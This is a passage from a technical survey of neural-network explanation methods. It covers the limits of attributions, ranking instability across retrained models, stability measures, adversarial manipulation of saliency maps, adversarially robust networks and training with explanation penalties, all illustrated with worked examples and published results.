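Training may rarely produce models like g. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure that their theorem does not account for, so they also looked at average performance.

They first considered models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They found that the attribution and the slope at x = 1 had opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models. Their proof requires the baseline values to average zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2 per cent of the models.

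They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test items per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and reran the network. This showed whether raising the feature actually increased the score more than lowering it, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the feature. In almost every experiment, using SHAP or integrated gradients to answer these two questions was close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

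The test for the first question put SHAP and integrated gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage, because it took a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the score. This rule fails even for f(t) = t. At t = −1, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is −1, although raising t raises the score. Dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus the baseline would correct the sign. The tabular data were centred on zero, so many values fell below the baseline. This may partly explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, though its results were still often close to guessing. The image experiments also treated every pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

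Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Running the lender's model at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to tell f from g. The gradient can also tell them apart, but it is reliable only for small enough changes, and how small depends on the model.

Questions about many features at once need many more runs of the model. In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5 per cent can change the score by more than 1 per cent. If the score cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, an attribution can still help users decide what to test, as the heatmaps of the horse photographs did.

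### Rankings that change with retraining

Some users want only a ranking of the features, perhaps to report the main predictors of a disease. Caraker and colleagues consider what happens to such a ranking when developers retrain the model. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if, for every model, it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
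- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" here doesn't mean the same as completeness, which requires attributions to add up. "Faithful" is narrower than usual, because the ranking only has to match the attributions, even if they don't reflect what the model does.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders. Suppose a head and legs always appear together in the photographs. One network uses only the head and another uses only the legs, so they give the same scores but opposite rankings. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both networks. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to one of the networks.

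Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often equally good models rank features in opposite orders.

Most of the evidence comes from 50 XGBoost models trained on measurements of breast tumour cells. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The order of two closely correlated measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a flip rate of 48 per cent, close to the maximum of 50. Correlation alone did not make the order unstable. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2 per cent of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. Some of the instability came from changing the test data along with the random seed. With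 fixed test data, the share of pairs that flipped more than 10 per cent of the time fell from 37 to 23 per cent.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10 per cent, which was true of 52 datasets (68 per cent). The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among those with 20 or more.

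The survey presents 68 per cent as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models would miss about two-thirds of the pairs whose true flip rate is 10 per cent. But the figure could also be too high, because a pair with a true flip rate of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. In a dataset with 50 such pairs, all independent, at least one would cross it about 98 per cent of the time. The survey therefore shows that unstable pairs are common in tree models, but not that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

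### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance, and reporting a tie when the remaining difference between features is too small to trust. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent.

Harder cases need more models. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, averages of 25 models still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time. Averages of 50 never flipped, but there were only 50 models, so every average may have used the same ones. The paper's formula suggests that about 120 models would be needed to bring the rate down to 5 per cent.

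This approach requires extra training, leaves tied features unordered, and describes a typical model instead of the one in use. Caraker and colleagues recommend that anyone debugging a particular model still look at its own attributions, with a warning about instability.

### Evidence from neural networks

The theorem applies to any type of model that meets its condition. If two features are completely interchangeable in the data, swapping their input connections in a network produces an equally good network with the two attributions swapped. Real features are rarely this interchangeable. In a convolutional network, the connections for two pixels also generally can't be swapped, because the network applies the same filters across the whole image.

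There is much less experimental evidence for neural networks than for trees. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on the tumour data, and 87 per cent of all feature pairs had flip rates above 10 per cent. They used KernelSHAP, which relies on random samples, so they also explained a single network 20 times with different samples. Only 11 per cent of pairs then had flip rates above 10 per cent, which suggests that most of the instability came from retraining, at least on this one dataset with 30 features.

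They also trained DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with five random seeds. When neighbouring words were ranked by attention, their order was unstable for 14.5 per cent of pairs. They call this result preliminary because attention weights are not attributions of the kind they studied. Their extension of the theory to extremely wide networks is a conjecture.

Kamp and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to expect explanations to be more stable when a network has learned a clear signal. They trained BERT and ModernBERT to recognise statements about causes, using texts of three sentences in every possible order. Both networks had F1 scores above 0.98. For each explanation method, they compared how often the top-ranked word fell in each sentence under different seeds. The average distance between seeds was only 0.03 to 0.15, where 0 means no difference. These distances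 compare frequencies over the whole dataset, so the top-ranked word in a particular text could still change from seed to seed.

### Matching the attribution to the question

Attributions can still be correct despite the theorems. For the model g, an attribution of 1 correctly explains why the score is 1 instead of 0, but reading it as the effect of a small change is a mistake.

Knowing more about the model can make some of these inferences safe. If a lender guarantees that the score never falls as t rises, a user can rule out g. But a positive attribution still wouldn't show that raising t would increase the score, because the score might have levelled off, as it has for x1 in the three-input network.

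Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results. Their theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it requires inputs with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But they are right that a Shapley value near zero doesn't show that an input has no effect. For example, with the score x1·x2 − 0.5·x1, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), adding x1 first lowers the score by 0.5 and adding it after x2 raises the score by 0.5, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Yet changing x1 from 1 to 0 while x2 stays at 1 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.

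Whether to use one model or an average also depends on what the explanation is for. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 equally plausible XGBoost models and 6,602 refused applicants. For 43.2 per cent of the applicants, the main reason for refusal changed with the model, most often between salary and bonus. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable main reason, which would suit a study of what usually drives such refusals. But a refusal notice has to explain the actual decision, so it should rely on the model that made that decision, even if retraining would change the main reason.

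## Explanations and adversarial robustness

Retraining a network can change its explanations. Research on adversarial examples has shown that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can also transform the explanation, even while the output stays the same. It has also shown that networks trained to resist adversarial examples have clearer gradient maps than ordinary networks. People often merge these two findings, but neither implies the other, since a network could have clear maps that change abruptly from one input to the next, or blurry maps that hardly change.

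### Measuring stability

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation that any nearby input can cause:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x, r is the distance that counts as nearby, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, which gives a local Lipschitz estimate:

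L(x) = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ over the same y

Lower values mean a more stable explanation. In the three-input network, suppose x1 falls from 0.51 to 0.49 while x2 = 0.5 and x3 = 1. The score falls only from 1.20 to 1.19, but x1 + x2 drops below 1, which switches on the first hidden unit.

| Method | At x1 = 0.51 | At x1 = 0.49 | Change | Change ÷ 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0.2) | 1.41 | 71 |
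| SmoothGrad, noise 0.2 | (0.49, 0.49, 0.2) | (0.51, 0.51, 0.2) | 0.04 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.505, 0.495, 0.2) | (0.49, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.016 | 0.8 |

Both measures use the worst nearby input, and here an even smaller change switches the unit on. The gradient's Lipschitz estimate at x1 = 0.51 is therefore 200, and it would grow without limit as the input approached the switching point. Max-sensitivity would stay at 1.41, and Yeh and colleagues prefer it partly because it remains finite.

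A stable explanation can still be worthless. Yeh and colleagues point out that an algorithm that returns the same constant for every input has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0. They also acknowledge that some explanations should vary because the model itself is sensitive.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explanations can change greatly when the input barely changes. They made two nearly identical photographs of a dog, which a network labelled "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps looked very different. On handwritten digits, small changes to the input affected the explanations from every method they tested, and LIME's most of all. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling. They give no threshold for acceptable stability and use their measure only to compare methods.

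### Attacks on explanations

An attacker can search for the small changes to an input that most alter its explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, did this for 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They limited how much each pixel could change and required the network's label to stay the same. They attacked explanations produced by the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

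Even when Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the old and new maps shared on average less than 30 per cent of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. The maps did keep their overall shape. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps far more and could move the highlighted area to another part of the picture. In one photograph, which the network still correctly labelled "trailer truck", the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

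Influence functions were vulnerable too. Ghorbani and colleagues used a network that classified images as roses or sunflowers, and altered 200 test photographs to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. On average, only two of the original five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated, whereas random changes of a similar size left a rank correlation of about 0.8.

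Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new heatmap in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap closely matched the heatmap of a cat photograph. In another case, the heatmap displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 photographs each. The network's label never changed, and its outputs typically moved by only about 0.001.

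These attacks alter only the input, but developers can also build models whose explanations mislead people, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows.

### Curvature and smoothing

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to nonlinearity and the large number of inputs. They consider a score g(w·x), where g is a nonlinear function and w·x is a weighted sum of d inputs. If the vector w has length 1 and its weights are equal in size, each weight has size 1/√d. Changing every input by ε in the worst direction then moves the sum by ε√d. With ε = 0.01, the sum moves by 0.1 for 100 inputs and by 10 for a million.

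This model, however, cannot show how the bright area moves to another part of a picture. Its gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, so the attributions grow or shrink together and their ranking stays the same. Changing the ranking requires at least two hidden units that respond to different inputs, as in the three-input network.

Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric account that covers such networks. All the inputs with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. For example, the three-input network gives both (0.51, 0.5, 1) and (0.49, 0.5, 1.05) a score of 1.2. The surface folds sharply between them, and the gradient turns by about 82 degrees.

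They prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn between two inputs p and q with the same score:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature of the surface near p, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C depends on the weights. On a strongly curved surface, this route can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two photographs that look alike can have very different explanations.

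The limit does not apply to ReLU networks, whose surfaces consist of flat pieces joined at sharp folds. It applies to networks that use a smooth version of ReLU called softplus, provided that the gradient does not come too close to zero:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which replaces ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation but keeps ReLU for the network's predictions. A large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and a small β rounds off ReLU's sharp bend. In their experiments, lowering β recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated photographs. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that this was much harder.

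With β = 10, the three-input network's gradients for x1 and x2 rise only from 0.475 to 0.525 as x1 falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well on image networks, but this is too low for such a small network. At (1, 1, 1), it gives gradients of (0.27, 0.27, 0.15) instead of (0, 0, 0.2). This ranks x1 and x2 above x3, although slight changes to x1 and x2 don't affect the original network's score.

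SmoothGrad has a similar effect to β-smoothing, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent for a single ReLU unit with a suitable distribution of noise. For deeper networks, their evidence is that the two methods produce similar-looking heatmaps. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient magnitude and σ is the noise level. This bound also holds for ReLU networks. For the three-input network with σ = 0.2, it is about 3.6, compared with an estimate of 200 for the plain gradient at x1 = 0.51. Halving σ doubles the bound, but adding inputs does not change it unless G also grows.

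Smoothing need not make an explanation less faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity on handwritten digits from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

### Whether an unstable explanation is wrong

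In the three-input network, (0, 0, 0.2) and (1, 1, 0.2) are both exact gradients. Lowering x1 by 0.001 leaves the score unchanged when x1 is 0.51, but lowers the score by 0.001 when x1 is 0.49. A method that gave the same explanation for both inputs would be wrong about the effect of such small changes for at least one of them.

A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered input, so Ghorbani and colleagues likewise blame the network rather than the method when their attacks change the map. They still want users to be cautious, because an invisible change to a scan could lead a doctor who examines the highlighted part to look in a different place.

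The gradient is a poor guide to larger changes, however. At x1 = 0.51, it implies that removing x1 would not affect the score, but the score would fall by 0.5, from 1.2 to 0.7. More generally, Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model near some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed. The conflict is between describing the model accurately at one point and describing it accurately on average around that point.

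Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one photograph and not the next. Someone using the model to learn about the subject it was trained on needs the evidence that the model uses consistently. They argue that explanations for this second purpose may even need to be more stable than the model.

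Hiding instability seems the greater risk in safety checks. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a smoothed map may leave background pixels dark even though the network is very sensitive to them. Many attacks on predictions exploit that sensitivity. An analyst who shows a smoothed map should therefore report the amount of smoothing and also check the unsmoothed gradient.

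### Clearer maps from robust networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that if gradients need so much smoothing, the fault may lie in the networks. They trained networks to keep both the error and its gradient small, by minimising

error + λ · ‖gradient of the error with respect to the input‖²

On pictures of digits and letters, the resulting gradients were smoother and easier to read. The networks also resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. Examples made to fool these networks still worked, but often looked to people like the wrong class too, such as a different digit.

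Adversarial training is a more common defence. At each step, it searches for a small change to every training input that increases the error as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues described an "unexpected benefit" of this method, which was that the networks' gradient maps showed recognisable structures from the input photograph, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

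Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance for a linear classifier. Suppose it assigns one class when the score w·x is positive and another when it is negative. The gradient is w, and the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label is

robustness = |x·w| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

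where θ is the angle between the input and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the same quantity the alignment, because it is largest when the gradient is proportional to the input. For a linear classifier, then, being more robust means having a gradient map that looks more like the picture.

Take a picture with just two pixels, x = (2, 1), and three linear classifiers that each give it a score of 2:

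| Gradient | Straight-line distance to a different label | Change needed in every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (2, −2) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When robustness is measured by straight-line distance, the best gradient is (0.8, 0.4), which is a dimmer copy of the picture. The gradient (2, −2) looks nothing like the picture, and a small change to the picture can reverse the decision of a classifier with that gradient.

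The relation is looser for neural networks. Etmann and colleagues show that, in ReLU networks without biases, a robustness estimate based on the local gradient still equals the alignment if the alignment compares the predicted class with its nearest rival. With biases, the alignment plus a bias term is only an upper limit on that estimate. The bias term can be large. At (1, 1, 1), with a threshold of 0.5, the three-input network has an alignment of 1 and a bias term of 2.5. The distance to the nearest input with a different label, estimated from the local gradient, is therefore 3.5, but the true distance is 1.19.

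Etmann and colleagues tested the relation between robustness and alignment by training networks with different strengths of gradient penalty. The typical alignment rose with robustness on ImageNet, while on handwritten digits it rose and then levelled off. They caution against equating alignment with interpretability. A gradient might correctly show that a digit would look like another one if some black pixels were white. But black pixels have the value 0, so the gradient's values at those pixels add nothing to x·w, and they lower the alignment by making w longer.

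### Why the maps become sparse

Robust networks' gradient maps are often sparse as well, with most values close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the usual limit on attacks, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its gradient. For small ε, the score falls by about

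ε · Σ_i |∂f/∂x_i|

The sum is the L1 norm of the gradient. A network can resist such attacks by keeping this norm small, so the training implicitly penalizes it.

An L1 penalty tends to set small values to exactly zero. In the two-pixel example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) give the same score, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.2. Each unit of gradient adds 2 to the score on the brighter pixel and only 1 on the dimmer one, but increases the penalty equally on both, so the penalty for a given score is smallest when only the brighter pixel is used. A penalty on the sum of squares would favour (0.8, 0.4), for which the sum is 0.8 instead of 1, because removing a small value barely reduces the sum of squares. The right-hand column of the table shows that (1, 0) is the most robust choice when the attacker can change every pixel by the same amount.

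Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of units grow while ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at suitable rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible expected error and, among all such classifiers, minimises

average of Σ_i |∂f/∂x_i| over the data + α · (complexity of f)

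where complexity depends on how large the weights must be and α sets its importance. The theorem covers an objective that matches standard adversarial training only for certain ways of measuring error, though the two gave very similar results in their experiments.

In experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against stronger attacks produced gradients with smaller L1 norms and more values near zero. Training against even weak attacks made the gradients sparser while leaving accuracy about the same. Training against attacks limited by L2 (straight-line) distance did not increase sparsity, which supports the explanation based on the L1 norm.

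### Whether clearer maps are more faithful

The gradient exactly measures how sensitive a network is to tiny input changes, whether or not the network is robust, so adversarial training cannot make the gradient more accurate. Adversarial training produces a different network, and the clear map describes that network. A developer who wants to know why an existing network labels huskies as wolves won't find out from a robust network's map.

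Sparsity can also result from saturation, which is why the three-input network's gradient at (1, 1, 1) leaves out the two inputs that account for most of the score. Lunk and colleagues expect the L1 penalty to make gradients zero for many inputs and sparse for those near the boundary between classes. A nearly blank map could therefore mean only that the network is confident.

Clearer gradients could still describe larger changes more accurately if the robust network is closer to linear around each input. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered both the max-sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. More recent results are mixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on pictures of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNette). The table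 shows their results for the plain gradient, with the ordinary network first:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack (%) | Sparsity | Output-side instability | ROAD faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 → 70.8 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

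Sparsity is 0 when all attributions are equal and close to 1 when only one is nonzero. Sparsity rose on every dataset, but faithfulness hardly changed. For integrated gradients, faithfulness improved on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and fell slightly on FMNIST.

The effect on stability depended on the measure. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the pictures, the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less than the ordinary networks' maps. Output-side instability, however, got worse. It is the largest value, over nearby inputs with the same label, of

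(relative change in the explanation) / (change in the class scores)

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the increase as a drawback of adversarial training, but the formula could produce it even if the explanations had become more stable. If an explanation changes by 10 per cent while the class scores move by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If robust training reduces the movement in the scores to 0.1, the ratio rises to 1 for the same change in the explanation. The formula also inflates the ratio for sparse maps, because it divides each attribution's change by the attribution itself. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011, which no viewer would notice, counts as a tenfold change.

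Bhusal and colleagues also added a layer that blurs the network's activation maps during adversarial training. The layer reduced output-side instability on all three datasets, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. They asked 65 graduate students experienced in computer vision to rate gradient maps from FMNIST and CIFAR-10 on a five-point scale. The average rating for trust in the classification was 2.02 for maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 for maps from adversarially trained networks and 3.14 for maps from adversarially trained networks with the blurring layer. But on these two datasets the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors on unaltered pictures as the ordinary ones. The ratings show that the maps were more plausible, but not that they helped anyone understand the networks, because the students did not have to predict what the networks would do.

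### From stable explanations to robust predictions

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) train networks to have stable explanations, hoping to make their predictions robust. They rely on a form of completeness in which the attributions for each class add up to that class's score, as they do in CAM.

Suppose a network scores a photograph 5 for "horse" and 2 for "car". To change the label to "car", an attacker must close a gap of 3 by lowering the horse score, raising the car score or both. Each heatmap adds up to its class score, so the two heatmaps together must change by at least 3. In general, for true class y and wrong class y′,

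½ · (change in the heatmap for y + change in the heatmap for y′) ≥ ½ · (score for y − score for y′)

where the change in a heatmap is the sum of the absolute changes in its values, and the scores on the right are those of the original photograph. If training keeps the left side below this limit for all small changes, no small change can turn y into y′.

Earlier researchers found it fairly easy to fool a classifier without visibly changing its heatmap. Boopathy and colleagues reply that those researchers checked the heatmap for only one class. For example, an attacker could raise the score for the class "car" from 2 to 6 without changing the heatmap for "horse". The change would show up only in the heatmap for "car".

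Boopathy and colleagues tested two versions of their training. One penalises the largest change in the heatmaps that any small change to the input can cause. The other penalises the change in the heatmaps caused by an ordinary adversarial example. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that the networks classified correctly, for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. The training used changes of up to 0.3 per pixel for the digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

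| Training | Digits: no attack | 0.3 | 0.4 | CIFAR-10: no attack | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Stable heatmaps, worst case | 95.0 | 79.0 | 14.0 | 73.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Stable heatmaps, adversarial examples | 95.0 | 84.5 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Adversarial examples, both penalties | 95.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

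On digits, adversarial training did better than training for stable heatmaps up to the attack strength used in training, but it failed completely against stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, training for stable heatmaps already did better at the training strength. Penalising changes only in the true class's heatmap worked poorly, with 12.5 per cent of digits classified correctly at an attack strength of 0.3.

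Adversarial training also made the heatmaps more stable, even though it was not designed to. In a test on digits, an attacker tried to change the heatmaps by altering pixels by up to 0.3. The rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was −0.09 for an ordinary network, 0.86 after adversarial training and 0.91 after training for worst-case stability.

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that robust explanations alone can make predictions robust, but their proof does not require the explanations to be faithful. The same limit would hold for an algorithm that divided each class score equally among all the pixels, because it would satisfy completeness. Its heatmaps would be uniformly grey, and keeping them stable would only mean keeping the class scores stable. CAM heatmaps contain more information, and stabilising them may help for other reasons, but the proof uses only their totals.

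## Training models with explanations

Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to keep their heatmaps stable, whatever the heatmaps showed. Developers can also decide what an explanation should show and train the network until its explanations match. For example, if a heatmap shows that a horse classifier relies on the source tag, they can penalise the classifier whenever its heatmap marks the tag.

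The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, then has two terms:

loss = prediction error + λ · distance(explanation, target)

The target may be another network's heatmap or a region that a person has marked, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. Training requires calculating how each weight affects the explanation. If the explanation is a gradient, this means computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes more time and memory.

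Researchers have used explanations in training for four purposes: to stop a network from relying on irrelevant features, to pass knowledge from one network to another, to produce training data, and to make a network easier to explain later.

### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask a, where a_i is 1 if feature i should be irrelevant to the label and 0 otherwise. They add the penalty

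λ · Σ_i (a_i · ∂/∂x_i Σ_k log p_k)²

where p_k is the network's probability for class k. The penalty pushes the gradient towards zero for the marked features. They chose not to reward large gradients for relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should be small when the network is far from changing its decision.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the penalty classified 99.6 per cent of the training pictures correctly, but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. Penalising the gradient on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the level for pictures without squares.

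Choosing λ is difficult because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size. If nobody knows which features are irrelevant, they suggest training a series of networks, each penalised for using the features that had the largest gradients in earlier ones, so that an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second network already had normal accuracy, but some later ones used the squares again.

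Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise groups of features instead. Their method uses contextual decomposition, which splits a score into β(S), the part due to a group of features S, and a remainder. The penalty is λ · Σ_S |β(S) − target|, and it does not require computing the gradient of a gradient. In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training images and a different one in the test images. The ordinary network and one with a gradient penalty were both right 0.2 per cent of the time. Penalising single pixels, which show colour but not shape, raised accuracy to only 31.0 per cent.

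In a more realistic case, about half of the harmless skin lesions in a collection of photographs had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones did. Rieger and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random cancerous lesion above a random harmless one, on photographs without patches:

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out photographs with patches | 0.88 |
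| Penalty on gradients at the patches | 0.75 |
| Penalty on the patches' contribution to the score | 0.89 |

The penalty did only slightly better than leaving out the affected photographs. Gradients may have done poorly partly because memory limits prevented a wide search for good settings.

The target for a feature's importance can also be above zero. On the COMPAS data, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give race more importance. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly marked for jail fell from 47 to 39 per cent for black defendants and from 22 to 20 per cent for white defendants. When race was hidden from the network, the shares were 44 and 23 per cent. This use of explanations relies on the developer's judgement about what a network should use, and Rieger and colleagues warn that a biased target will produce a biased model.

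### Teachers, mixed pictures and weak labels

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, use a large network's maps to train a smaller one. Their "attention" is unrelated to the attention weights in language models. It is a map of how active a layer is at each position p, calculated from the layer's activation maps A_k as

Q(p) = Σ_k A_k(p)²

The penalty is the distance between the small network's map and the large network's map, after scaling both to length 1. On CIFAR-10, it reduced one small network's error from 8.77 to 7.93 per cent, while copying all the activations instead of the map reduced it to 8.51 per cent. The large network's error was 6.31 per cent. On ImageNet, the penalty reduced error from 30.4 to 29.3 per cent.

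Matching the teacher's input gradients also reduced another network's error from 13.5 to 12.1 per cent. But keeping the gradients small, without a teacher, reduced it to 12.5 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the teacher's explanations. The method also doesn't check whether the teacher uses the right evidence, so if the teacher relied on a source tag, the student could learn to do the same.

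Explanations can also help developers make new training pictures. A common technique called mixup blends two pictures and their labels, but the blend may hide the object in one of them. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) uses saliency maps to choose which regions to keep from each picture and to move important regions so they stay visible. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes a loop that finds regions whose removal shifts the network's prediction towards another class, fills them in, and adds the altered pictures to the training data.

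Weakly supervised localisation uses explanations as labels. Developers train a classifier on pictures labelled only "horse" or "no horse", then treat the bright part of its heatmap as the horse's location. This saves people from drawing outlines, but if the classifier relies on fences to recognise horses, the next network trained on these labels will learn to identify fences as horses.

### Making a model easier to explain

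The methods so far change what a network's explanations contain or use them as data. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, instead want the explanations to be more accurate, whatever they contain. Their method, ExpO, samples m points x_j near each training input, fits the best linear function g to the network's outputs there, and penalises the remaining error:

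(1/m) · Σ_j (f(x_j) − g(x_j))²

This is close to what LIME does when it explains a trained model. The penalty still allows the network to be sensitive to its inputs, because a linear fit to a steep linear function has no error.

If the nearby points are the eight masks of the three-input network, the best linear fit misses every score by 0.25, so the penalty is 0.0625. Training could reduce the penalty to zero by changing the network to 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.2·x3. LIME's explanation would then be exact, but a photograph showing only a horse's head would score 0.5 instead of 1. ExpO therefore improves explanations by changing the model, and the prediction error limits how much it can change the model.

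Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on tables of data such as house prices and hospital records. In the regression tests, ExpO often cut the error of explanations from LIME and a similar method by more than half, and by about a quarter at worst. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. A user study tested interpretability with a task, which is better evidence than a rating. People who had to use explanations to change a model's prediction found this easier with the ExpO model.

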